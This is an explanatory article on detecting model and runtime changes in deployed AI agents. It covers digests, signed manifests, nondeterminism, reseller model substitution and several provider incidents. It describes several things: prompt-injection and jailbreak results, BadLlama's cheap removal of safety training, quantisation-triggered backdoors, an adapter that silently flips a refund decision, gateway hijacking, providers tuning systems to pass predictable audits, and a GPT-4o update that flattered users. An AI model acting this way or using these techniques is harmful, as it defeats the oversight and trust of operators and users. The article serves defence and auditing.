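# Model and runtime changes in deployed AI agents as a security signal

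## What a deployed agent is made of and what can change

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions as well as words. The model plans, calls tools such as a database lookup or a payment function, reads the results and continues until the task ends. Before an organisation gives an agent access to customer records, source code or money, it usually tests the agent and bases its approval on the results. The approval therefore applies to one *configuration*, meaning everything that determines how the agent behaves: the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), any adapters, the prompts, tools, filters and sampling settings, and the serving software, hardware and routing. The *approved configuration* is the recorded configuration that passed the tests and was authorised. The *runtime* is the part of the configuration, both software and hardware, that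 runs the model and the agent's own code.

Any of these parts can change later while the agent keeps its name and permissions. A supplier might fix a fault, a host might compress the weights to save memory, or an intruder might swap a file. To treat such a change as a security signal, one needs to know which parts exist, who controls each of them, and how much the agent's answers vary when no part has changed.

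### From model identifier to answer

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, use a customer-support agent handling a refund dispute as their running example. When the customer writes in, the agent's code assembles a text for the model that contains the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the conversation so far, the refund policy and account history, and a description of each available tool (lookup, refund, credit and escalation). The operator writes most of this text and can see when it changes, but some of it changes without an edit. For example, the prompt template of Meta's Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026, *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*) discovered this when their test runs crossed midnight. The date alone caused outputs that would otherwise have agreed to diverge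 by up to 37.6% between GPUs (the graphics processors that run most models).

The agent's code sends the text with a *model identifier*, the name or version string it uses to request a model. A router or gateway reads the identifier and picks the model and the machine. The model behind some identifiers changes over time. OpenAI's `chat-latest` points to a model currently in use in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists four releases or updates under that name between May 5 and August 6, 2026. For other identifiers, the model depends on the route. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the alias `opus` selects Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's own API and Opus 4.6 on Microsoft Foundry, according to Anthropic's *Model configuration*.

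The model can also change in the middle of a task. If the requested model is overloaded, Claude Code can try up to three fallback models from the user's list, then return to the first choice on the next message. Filters cause a longer-lasting switch. These are separate programs, often small classifiers, that inspect a request or an answer and can block it. When the filters on Opus 5.5 flag a request as cybersecurity, Claude Code by default re-runs it on the older Opus 4.8, and the session stays there until the user switches back. A repository that contains security material can trigger this on the first request, before the user has typed anything unusual. Claude Code shows a notice in the main conversation. Developers who call the API directly get a single response that names the model that answered, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. Inspect, the testing tool of the UK's AI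 Security Institute, stores that name for every generation, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*. An operator who wants to know later which model issued a refund has to keep the model name.

The request then reaches the weights, which are stored in files controlled by the developer if the model is closed and by whoever hosts it if the model is open. An adapter is a small extra set of weights, produced by further training, that the serving software combines with the main ones. It can change the model's behaviour without changing a single byte of the main weight file. *Quantisation* lowers the precision of the weights, for instance from 16 bits each to four. In that case, the software divides the weights into small groups and rounds every weight in a group to one of sixteen levels. A model with seven billion weights shrinks from about 14 gigabytes to a little over 3.5 and runs on cheaper machines,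 but this adds a rounding error to each weight.

Serving software, such as vLLM, SGLang or llama.cpp, loads the model's weights and uses the hardware to compute scores for possible next tokens. Sampling settings determine how those scores become text. The agent's code parses the text, runs any tool it calls, and returns the result to the model for another round. Third parties own many of these tools, so a live database or web service may return a different result for the same call.

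| Layer | Who can change it | Who can see the change |
|---|---|---|
| Router or gateway | The API provider or cloud reseller; the operator, for its own gateway | Whoever runs it; a customer only where the response names the model that answered |
| Weights | The developer of a closed model; the host of an open one | Whoever holds the files |
| Adapters | Whoever runs the serving software | The same party; the main weight file gives no sign |
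| Numerical precision | The host | The host; a customer only if the host discloses it |
| System prompt | The operator; a provider may add instructions of its own | Each party sees its own part |
| Tools | The operator, and the owner of each outside tool | The operator sees its tool list, but not a change inside an outside tool |
| Filters | The provider, host or operator, each for its own | The owner; a customer sees refusals and announced fallbacks |
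| Sampling settings | The operator, per request; the provider, for defaults and sampling code | The operator sees the values it sends |
| Serving software | The host | The host; a customer may notice a difference in speed or wording |
| Hardware | The host or its cloud supplier | The host, as far as its supplier reports it |

### Four positions of observation

An operator that runs its own weights can see the most. It can inspect every file, record every software version and keep most layers unchanged for as long as it likes. If it rents its machines, it still depends on the cloud company for the hardware.

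When a third party hosts an open-weight model, the customer knows which model should answer, because the developer has published it, and can run a reference copy for comparison. But the customer cannot see the host's machines. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that a host may claim equivalence while serving a version that has been modified, quantised or distilled (replaced by a smaller model trained to imitate the original). They stress that some hosts do this for efficiency and others out of malice. Serving a different or altered model under the name of the one requested is called *model substitution*.

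Customers of a closed API have no reference copy. They can run *black-box tests*, which use only what the API returns, and read what the provider publishes. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises that the weights behind a model identifier never change, but warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can. It says an infrastructure update is the most likely cause when a stable model starts to behave unexpectedly. OpenAI has published similar notices. In February 2026 it made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by reworking its serving software, without changing the weights. In March it repaired the image encoder of GPT-5.4, kept the model's name, and told customers that some answers about images might improve. Both notices are useful, but customers cannot check either from outside.

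A service that receives requests from someone else's agent, such as a bank whose payment system takes orders from a customer's assistant, has the least visibility into the agent. It sees credentials and requests but usually cannot send the model test questions. *Dynamic Attestation for AI Agent Communication* (Jiang and Wang, 2025), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force that expired in May 2026, addresses this situation. Because an agent's models, tools and policies may change while a connection stays open, the draft proposes that the service be able to demand fresh evidence before a high-impact operation. The evidence would come through *remote attestation*, in which a machine gives a distant party signed evidence of the hardware and software it is running. The distant party compares this evidence with the values it expects from an approved configuration and decides whether to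 go ahead.

### Digests, signatures and pinned versions

A *digest* is a short value that a cryptographic hash function computes from data. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit digest from a file of any size, and changing a single bit of a weight file produces an entirely different digest. Nobody knows a practical way to create a second file with the same SHA-256 digest, so an operator can record the digests of its files at approval and recompute them later to check that the files have not changed.

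A *digital signature* shows who made a file, which matching digests cannot. The publisher computes the signature from the digest with a private key, and anyone who has the corresponding public key can check it. The signature is reliable only as long as the private key stays private, and a valid signature does not show whether the file is safe.

*Version pinning* means requesting one fixed version instead of a name that follows the newest. *Silent model version, prompt, and deployment drift*, from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, lists this drift as a threat and prescribes controls that include pinning explicit versions and recording them in a registry. A pin's reliability depends on what prevents the version name from being reassigned. Ristea and Mavroudis compare this with Git, the system in which most programmers store code. Git derives a commit's identifier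 from a hash of its content, so the identifier cannot later refer to different content. A branch is designed to follow new work, while a tag marks a release by convention, though a maintainer can move it.

A pinned model identifier on a hosted API is like the tag, because the customer relies on the provider's promise to keep the model fixed. An identifier's format doesn't reliably show whether it is pinned. On Anthropic's API, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated version, while `claude-sonnet-4-6`, in the same format, is a pinned version.

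### Why identical requests can give different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

*T* is the temperature, a sampling setting. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, and a low one favours the highest-scoring token. At zero, the software skips the formula and takes the highest-scoring token. The *log probability*, or *logprob*, is the natural logarithm of a token's probability. A probability of one half has a logprob of about −0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred has a logprob of about −4.6. Some APIs return logprobs along with the text.

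Above temperature zero, the software draws the next token at random, so two runs can diverge at any token. Hydari and Iqbal show how an agent magnifies the difference. One changed token can turn a refund into an escalation, the tool then returns a different result, and every later step starts from a different state. But the draw comes from a pseudo-random generator, so it repeats exactly when the seed, model, context and numerical environment are the same.

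Setting the temperature to zero should remove the variation, but in practice it often doesn't. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of a sum affects its result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. To use its chips efficiently, a server processes several customers' requests in one batch, and the batch size affects how the chip splits up the enormous number of sums in a model call. Other customers' traffic can therefore change the last digits of a token's score, and when two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks.

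In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab sent an open model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different completions. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab replaced the arithmetic routines with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. In a separate speed test, the improved deterministic version took 42 seconds for a job that the standard software finished in 26. Operators who run the model weights themselves can also trade speed for determinism with SGLang's deterministic mode, introduced in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), but customers using someone else's API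 cannot make that change.

Hardware also causes variation, because different GPU models use different routines for the same multiplication. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), as summarised by Cooper and colleagues, found that accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition varied by up to 9% at temperature zero across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. The competition has only 30 problems, each worth more than three percentage points, so a few changed answers can produce a difference that large. Logprobs are a finer measure than these scores. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) argues for studying token probabilities directly, because they shift even where the text stays the same.

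### Change of configuration and change of behaviour

Comparing files and comparing answers can give opposite results, and *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) contains an example of each. The study ran open models through 80 multi-step tool-use tasks at temperature zero, one request at a time so that batching could not affect the results. Midway through, the project moved to another machine with the same type of GPU but a different version of the graphics driver. Despite this configuration change, the new machine reproduced every token and logprob in all 80 tasks when checked with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model quantised to four bits.

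An agent's behavior can also change even when nobody has altered its configuration, because of data left in the server's cache. An agent re-sends its whole growing transcript at each step, so servers save work by caching intermediate results for text they have already processed. With the same four-bit model, software, settings and random seed, and llama.cpp's caches left at their defaults, repeated runs differed in 20.0% to 28.7% of tasks, depending on the order in which the tasks arrived. Restoring the cache to a known state eliminated the differences between repeated runs. With cache reuse switched off, all ten configurations tested also repeated exactly.

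Quantisation made the model more sensitive to this effect. In a separate comparison, answers computed from cached results differed from freshly computed ones in 37.4% of tasks at 16 bits and 82.5% at 4 bits. On school mathematics problems, caching turned some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, with no detectable net change in accuracy. An operator who watched only the average score would have missed these changes.

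## Why a change calls for scrutiny

An operator who finds that an agent's configuration has changed has two reasons to investigate. First, the agent's approval was based on tests of the old configuration, and nobody has yet shown that the results hold for the new one, even if the provider announced the change and meant it as an improvement. Second, an attack or a fault may have caused the change. New tests can provide the missing evidence, but they may not reveal an intruder, because an agent can pass every test while someone else reads its traffic.

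### What a test result refers to

In ordinary software security, a vulnerability warning lists the affected versions, and a firmware audit can give the hash of the file examined. Someone reading the warning a year later can check whether it applies to their copy. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that evaluations of hosted AI systems lack this link between a finding and a specific version, because a model name does not specify which configuration produces the responses.

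To describe what is missing, they start with a set of identifiers $\mathcal{I}$ and a set of possible configurations $\mathcal{S}$. A *resolution* is a mapping

$$r:\mathcal{I}\to\mathcal{S}\cup\{\bot\}$$

that takes each identifier to the configuration it refers to, or to ⊥ if it leads nowhere. With a hosted model the outcome also depends on the circumstances *c* of the request, such as its time, the region and the type of account. The *context* *C* is the whole range of circumstances in which someone wants to rely on the identifier. An identifier *i* has *referential stability* in that context if it always leads to the same place:

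$$\text{stable}(r,i,C)\iff \text{there is one } s \text{ such that } r(i;c)=s \text{ for every } c\in C$$

A security claim about *i* is *bound* if the identifier is stable throughout the context where people will use the claim, and *s* is an actual configuration. Otherwise, it is *unbound*.

Suppose an auditor tests a hosted refund agent on March 1 and reports that it resisted 95 of 100 attacks. A bank wants to rely on this report for its European customers throughout March. On March 15 the provider gives half of the European accounts a new filter. The claim is bound for March 1 to 14, when every request reached the configuration the auditor tested, but it is unbound for the whole month. The agent with the new filter may resist as many attacks or more, but the auditor did not test it, and the bank cannot tell from the identifier which accounts the report covers.

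An unbound claim can therefore be true but hard to check. If a second auditor tests the same identifier in April and gets 80 out of 100, the first result may have been wrong, the two auditors may have tested differently, or the system may have changed. Regulators have already faced this problem. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's chatbot Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a group of US state attorneys general demanded corrections. Ristea and Mavroudis write that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI deployed to fix the problem.

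Their definitions treat an identifier as unstable when it leads to "materially different" configurations, but do not specify which differences are material. If every difference counts, hardly any claim about a hosted model is bound, since even OpenAI's dated model versions returned dozens of different backend labels over two months in their measurements. That seems too strict, given that a new graphics driver left every token unchanged in the tool-use study described earlier. An operator therefore has to decide which layers matter for each claim. For example, a claim about refusals depends heavily on the filters and the system prompt, and probably very little on the driver.

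### Measured effects on safety

An unbound claim matters because refusals and resistance to attack can change a great deal from one configuration to the next. In *Your model upgrade just broke your agent's safety*, Zang describes a customer's agent that moved from OpenAI's GPT-4o to the newer GPT-4.1. Its resistance to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in the input or in material the agent reads, fell from 94% to 71%, so the failure rate rose almost fivefold, from 6% to 29%. Zang explains that GPT-4.1 follows instructions more literally, including those hidden in a retrieved document. An output filter, stricter control of the tools and a new system prompt fixed the problem.

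Zang works for Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI applications. The figures come from the company's own tests of one agent, with no sample size given. They show that a voluntary upgrade from a reputable supplier can weaken an agent, but not how often this happens.

Filters can greatly change what a model does even when its weights stay the same. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had filters for topics such as cybersecurity and biology, while Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of cyber defenders, had its cybersecurity filters lifted. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 has the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model, yet the filters kept Fable 5 from making any progress in the company's tests of offensive tasks. Those tests did not include attempts to evade the filters. Zang also cites automated tests in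 which an earlier set of Anthropic filters cut the success rate of *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%.

A filter setting can also change as a side effect of an upgrade. Google's Gemini models have adjustable safety settings, and Zang points out that the defaults depend on the model. Some newer models block nothing unless the developer sets a threshold, while others block anything rated medium risk or higher. A developer who never chose a threshold could lose a filter just by requesting a newer model.

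Further training can cheaply remove almost all of a model's refusals. Zang cites BadLlama, a project that stripped the safety training from Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. The fastest method took about a minute. Standard fine-tuning took about five minutes on one GPU and cost less than $0.50. The project also produced an adapter of under 100 megabytes that had the same effect. An intruder with access to the serving software could load a file like this alongside the approved weights without altering them.

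### Updates and faults at the providers

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The Decoder (2025) reported that the cause was OpenAI giving too much weight to users' thumbs-up ratings in training. Users widely reported the problem before OpenAI withdrew the update (VentureBeat, 2025). OpenAI began the rollback on April 28, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that it had reached all free users and would reach paying users later that day.

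The model was called GPT-4o before, during and after the episode. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, noted that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch. Someone who tested it in early April could not tell from the name that their results no longer applied at the end of the month.

The following month, somebody changed Grok's system prompt without permission. Grok's account on the social network X began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts, and users quickly noticed. xAI said on May 15 that the edit, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time the day before, had bypassed its review process for prompt changes. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks to stop employees from editing them without review, and set up round-the-clock monitoring. Inspecting the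 weights would not have caught this edit, because it changed only the prompt.

Serving software caused the next major incident. Between early August and early September 2025, many users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were getting worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three overlapping infrastructure faults. The first sent some requests to the wrong servers and, in the worst hour on August 31, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ (2025). The second came from a change meant to make the servers faster. Anthropic says the change occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an answer to an English question might include Thai characters, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. This affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from August 25 to 28, and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic reversed the change. The third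 was a bug in a compiler, which translates code for a particular chip. For almost two weeks, it interfered with how Claude Haiku 3.5 selected tokens.

The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic admitted its staff had overlooked the problems for too long. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints hard to interpret. For example, customers who used Claude through third-party platforms never saw the corrupted characters. Anthropic had found the causes and deployed fixes by September 12, and it closed the incident on September 17, according to its *Model output quality* (2025). It also added tests for unexpected characters to its release process.

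A customer who saw Thai characters in an English answer could not have known that a speed improvement had caused them. Tampering with the model, or a memory error that corrupted the loaded weights, might have looked the same. A sudden change in behaviour therefore deserves an investigation, even though the cause is usually innocent.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The 2025 incidents began inside the companies that ran the models, but in June 2026 a government order forced a change on thousands of customers at once. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12 it received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

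The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disputes the importance of this bypass, saying that its own older, less capable models and competing models could find the same vulnerabilities.

The effect on agents running Fable 5 depended on the product. GitHub (2026) suspended the model throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, and left the other Claude models available. Notion, which makes workplace software, announced that custom agents set to Fable 5 would use Opus 4.8 instead, in a notice preserved in Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026). The incident lasted almost 19 days.

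In Ristea and Mavroudis's terms, Fable 5 resolved to ⊥ (no model) in Copilot and to Opus 4.8 in Notion agents set to use Fable 5. The loss of the model in Copilot was more disruptive, but it was hard to miss. Notion's agents kept working, presumably with the same instructions and access to company documents, and their owners had to read the notice to learn that the model had changed.

Access returned on July 1 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Fable 5 hands blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. An owner who tested a Notion agent on June 10 would therefore have tested Fable 5 with its original filters. The agent then ran on Opus 4.8 until July, and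 afterwards on Fable 5 with the new filter.

### Resellers and redirected requests

Notion announced its model replacement, but some resellers appear to serve a different model without telling anyone. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models through their own accounts, bypass the developers' regional restrictions and do not document where they send requests. The study excluded documented channels such as Microsoft's Azure.

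Of 92 research projects from two 2024 conferences that called a language model through an API, 21 used at least one shadow API. Zhang and colleagues searched public code for the web addresses of these APIs and identified 17 services, which appeared in 187 papers. Individuals who did not clearly disclose their identity ran 15 of the 17 services.

The team requested eight models from each of three popular services, labelled A, E and H, for a total of 24 endpoints. They sent every endpoint a set of test questions and analysed the answers with LLMmap, a program that finds the closest match among known models and measures how far the answers are from that match. They collected the data between September and December 2025.

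| Model requested | Closest match at A | Closest match at E | Closest match at H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Same model | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | Same model |
| GPT-5-mini | Same model, unusually distant | Same model | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Same model |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Same model, unusually distant | Same model | Same model |
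| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Same model | Same model | Same model |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Same model, unusually distant | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | Same model | DeepSeek-Chat |

LLMmap matched 11 of the 24 endpoints to a different model from the one requested. Three more matched the requested model, but their distance was over 25% greater than on the official API. To test LLMmap's accuracy, Zhang and colleagues set up three endpoints that served the stated model and three that served a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged a correct endpoint in 3% of trials and missed a substitute in 5%. A 3% false-positive rate would produce less than one false positive among 24 endpoints on average, so such errors are unlikely to explain eleven mismatches. However, the live services may differ from the test endpoints in ways that make errors more common.

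The table is better evidence that something was different than of which model was running. GPT-5 at A and E most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet its accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition was only 2.22 to 7.78 percentage points below the official API's. A model with nine billion weights would be unlikely to come so close to GPT-5. Two other mismatches point to a larger and more expensive model than the customer requested, which a dishonest reseller would have little reason to supply. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a match does not prove which model is running or whether the operator meant to deceive.

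A service can also perform badly when its model matches the expected one. All three services appeared to run the real Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 83.82% on the official API to about 37% on each of them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had switched off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. If so, the weights were correct and a changed setting caused the drop.

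The same study tested how the models responded to harmful requests disguised by jailbreak techniques. Under an attack that flips the characters in each sentence of the request, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash received an average harmfulness score of 0.90, while the resellers' versions scored 0.67 to 0.68. The resellers' versions may have scored lower because they reasoned less and failed to unscramble the text, rather than because they had better safeguards. Under a different attack, GPT-5-mini's score rose from 0.02 for the official version to 0.04 at service A, although both scores are very low. Someone who tested a reseller's version could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the official model, or the reverse.

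The price of an endpoint had no detectable relation to its loss of accuracy, though with only 24 endpoints the study could have missed a moderate effect. The results cover just three services, chosen partly for their popularity, and four of the original 17 had closed by the time the paper appeared.

The route an agent's requests take matters even if the reseller serves the right model. An agent finds its model through a web address in its settings. Zhang and colleagues identified shadow APIs by looking for code that replaced the official address but kept the official model identifier. An attacker who can edit an agent's settings could make the same replacement, and one who takes over the gateway that forwards its requests would not need to. Either attacker would receive everything the agent sends to its model, including customer records and confidential documents, and could replace the model's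 tool calls with their own. They could also pass nearly all requests to the genuine model and alter only an occasional payment. Tests of the agent's answers would probably miss this, so operators also need to check where the requests go.

A provider can also hide a change from its customers. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a provider that knows which questions an auditor is likely to ask and tunes the new configuration to answer them as the old one did. Even unlimited API access would not help an auditor whose questions the provider can predict.

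### Benign changes and the risk of refusing updates

Operators have good reason not to assume that a change is hostile, since most changes are harmless and providers make them constantly. An operator who treats every change as a possible attack will waste a lot of time and may start to ignore the warnings. But old test results don't apply to a new configuration, even when no attacker is involved. OpenAI meant to improve GPT-4o in April 2025, and Zang's customer chose to move to GPT-4.1, yet each change made the system worse in ways that mattered for safety.

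Another objection is that refusing updates is itself dangerous. Serving software needs security patches, and an operator who freezes every version to preserve approved behaviour also preserves known vulnerabilities. Several of the incidents above ended with a further change that a rule against all changes would have blocked. OpenAI restored an earlier GPT-4o, Anthropic reversed its faulty optimisation, and the new filter on Fable 5 closed the bypass that Amazon's researchers had found. Customers of a hosted API often can't refuse changes, since the provider can replace the serving software or retire a model without their consent.

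These are strong reasons to accept many updates, but an operator can still test them. Zang recommends pinning the model version, running the old and new versions through the same tests for prompt injection and tool misuse, and trying the new one on a sample of real traffic before switching. Such tests would have given the customer with the weakened agent a chance to add the output filter and tool controls before the upgrade went live. When a patch fixes a vulnerability that attackers are already exploiting, it makes sense to install it first and test afterwards, because the known danger outweighs the possibility of a new fault.

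Testing costs more when an operator cannot see what has changed. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that auditors in this position must either repeat their audits on a fixed schedule, even if nothing has changed, or treat every interaction as one with an uncertified system. An operator who knows that only a filter has changed can test refusals and blocked requests first and leave the other tests for later.

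## Recording the approved configuration and checking it on your own machines

An operator that runs its own model can look for changes by comparing files, which is quicker than testing the model's answers and also reveals changes too small to affect them. When the agent passes its tests, the operator records the approved configuration by listing the components, computing a digest of each one and signing the list. Software then checks the components against the list before the agent starts, as the server loads the model, and at intervals while the agent runs.

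### A manifest for a refund agent

Engineers call such a list a *manifest*. The example below describes a refund agent that runs on an open model with seven billion weights. The digests are made up and have four characters instead of the 64 in a real SHA-256 digest.

| Component | What the operator records | Digest |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Two files, 14 GB in total | `7c1e`, `a09b` |
| Adapter | None | None |
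| Tokenizer and chat template | One file each | `51da`, `0be7` |
| System prompt | Refund instructions, revision 12 | `c4f8` |
| Tool definitions | Lookup, refund, credit and escalation: descriptions and code | `9a63` |
| Container image | Serving software and the agent's own code | `2d70` |
| Precision | 16 bits, no quantisation at load | `f116` |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0, at most 800 tokens per answer | `84ce` |

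The tokenizer splits text into tokens, and the chat template combines the system prompt, messages and tool results into a single text for the model. Both are small files usually stored with the weights, and an edit to either can change the agent's answers. The operator should hash the template itself rather than its output, because some templates, such as Llama 3.2's, insert the current date, which would change the output's digest every day.

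Precision and sampling are settings, so the operator writes each to a small file and hashes the file. Precision needs its own entry because some serving software can quantise a model while loading it. The weight files on disk then still match the record, even though the model is running on rounded weights.

A container image packages a program with the libraries it needs. People usually request an image by a tag such as `latest`, which its publisher can move to a new image, so the manifest should use the digest. The image does not include the graphics driver or the GPU. The operator can record those as text and have a script read the current values from the machine.

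Tools are harder to record because an agent may acquire new ones while it runs. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes putting one digest of the complete tool list into the agent's certificate. Suppose an agent certified to write code and run unit tests adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Its tool list no longer matches the certificate, so it loses access until a person or organisation authorises the new list. The list includes a digest of the source code for each open-source tool, but for a closed tool it can include only a digest of the public description (the name, version and call format). A payment company could therefore rewrite its closed refund service without changing the agent's digest, as long as the description stayed the same.

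Once the list is complete, the operator computes a digest of the whole manifest *M*. Two settings files with the same contents in a different order have different digests, so the software first puts the manifest into a *canonical* form with fixed order and spacing:

$$R=\text{SHA-256}(\text{canonical}(M))$$

The root digest *R* identifies the entire recorded configuration. If any entries change, *R* changes too, and comparing the entries one by one shows which ones changed. An auditor can quote *R* in a test report to tie the results to one configuration, which reports on hosted models usually don't do.

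Hashing a large model takes time. At one gigabyte per second, the refund agent's weights take 14 seconds, but a one-terabyte model takes almost 17 minutes. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry coalition, recommends a separate digest for each file of a moderate or large model, so a computer can hash several files at once. For extremely large models, it suggests hashing portions of files.

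*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), an Internet Engineering Task Force draft that expired in October 2026, suggests hashing each layer of the model separately. The software then combines the digests in a *Merkle tree*, hashing them in pairs and then hashing pairs of the results until one digest remains. This makes the work easier to divide and lets an operator trace a mismatch to a particular layer.

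### Why the base weights can match when the model has changed

Suppose someone adds an adapter to the refund agent. The most common type, LoRA, leaves each large table of weights *W* untouched and adds the product of two much smaller tables, *B* and *A*. For an input *x*, the layer then computes

$$y=Wx+BAx$$

A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. In a typical small adapter, *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, so together they contain only 65,536 numbers.

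A toy model with two possible actions shows how little it takes to change a decision. The first row of *W* produces the score for "refund" and the second row the score for "escalate":

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad x=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Wx=\begin{pmatrix}3\\4\end{pmatrix}$$

The model escalates, by 4 to 3. Now someone loads an adapter:

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad Wx+BAx=\begin{pmatrix}5\\4\end{pmatrix}$$

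The model now issues the refund. The base weight file still contains 2, 1, 1 and 3, so its digest has not changed since approval. An operator who checks only that file will find nothing wrong.

The full manifest does reveal the change, because its adapter entry is "None". That explicit entry is needed because software that checks only the files on its list will not detect an extra one. The check also has to query the server for its loaded adapters, since the adapter file could be anywhere on the disk. In vLLM, for instance, an operator can allow users of the server's interface to load adapters while the model is running.

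Merging the adapter into the base weights creates a new file with a new digest. A signature on the original does not cover such derivatives, and CoSAI advises producers to sign each one separately, including fine-tuned, distilled and quantised versions.

Quantisation needs particular care. Sharif cites research in which attackers built models that appeared harmless at full precision but misbehaved once quantised, with a reported success rate of 88.7%. His draft proposes a signed record that links the quantised file to the original and lists the rounding error in each layer, so that a verifier can reject unusually large errors. This record could expose someone who alters weights during quantisation, but it may not help if the attacker prepared the original so that ordinary rounding causes the misbehaviour. Safety tests on the quantised version address this more directly, although they can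 miss behaviour that only a rare input triggers.

### What a signature and a bill of materials establish

A manifest is of little use if an intruder can edit it along with the files, so the operator signs it and keeps the private key off the machines that run the agent.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for this from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The format lists every file in the model with a digest and puts one signature over the whole list. The signature goes in a separate file, so the model doesn't have to be repackaged. To verify the model, the recipient's software checks the signature, then recomputes the digests of the files on disk and compares them with the signed list.

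The signer can use a company's existing keys and certificates, or Sigstore, a free service that issues a short-lived certificate to someone who proves their identity through an existing account. Sigstore also records signatures in a public log, where others can look for signatures that should not exist. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced version 1.0 of the signing tool, shows a verification command that includes the expected signer's identity. Anyone can validly sign a malicious model under their own name, so a verifier has to decide beforehand whose signature it will accept.

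An *AI bill of materials*, or AI-BOM, is a machine-readable inventory of what went into a model. It can list training datasets, the base model and software dependencies, and often includes the licence. On its own, it is a document that anyone with write access can change. CoSAI recommends that producers sign claims about a model, such as its origin or its score on a particular test. The recipient can then tell who made a claim and hold them responsible if it is false.

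A model's signature and its bill of materials can be separate files. The GitHub contributor ralphbean has asked whether the model signature should include digests of the other documents. If it does not, someone could remove the bill of materials and the model would still pass verification, so a recipient that depends on the bill of materials has to require it explicitly.

A signature shows that the files have not changed since a particular party signed them, but an insider could have tampered with the model before then. CoSAI recommends signing at the end of training as well as at publication, because someone could alter the files in between. The inventory may omit a dataset by mistake or on purpose. Neither the signature nor the inventory shows that the model resists prompt injection or that the server loaded the verified files.

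The developer's signature also covers only what the developer shipped, not the operator's refund prompt, tools or sampling settings, so the operator needs to sign its own manifest.

### What to record for a hosted model

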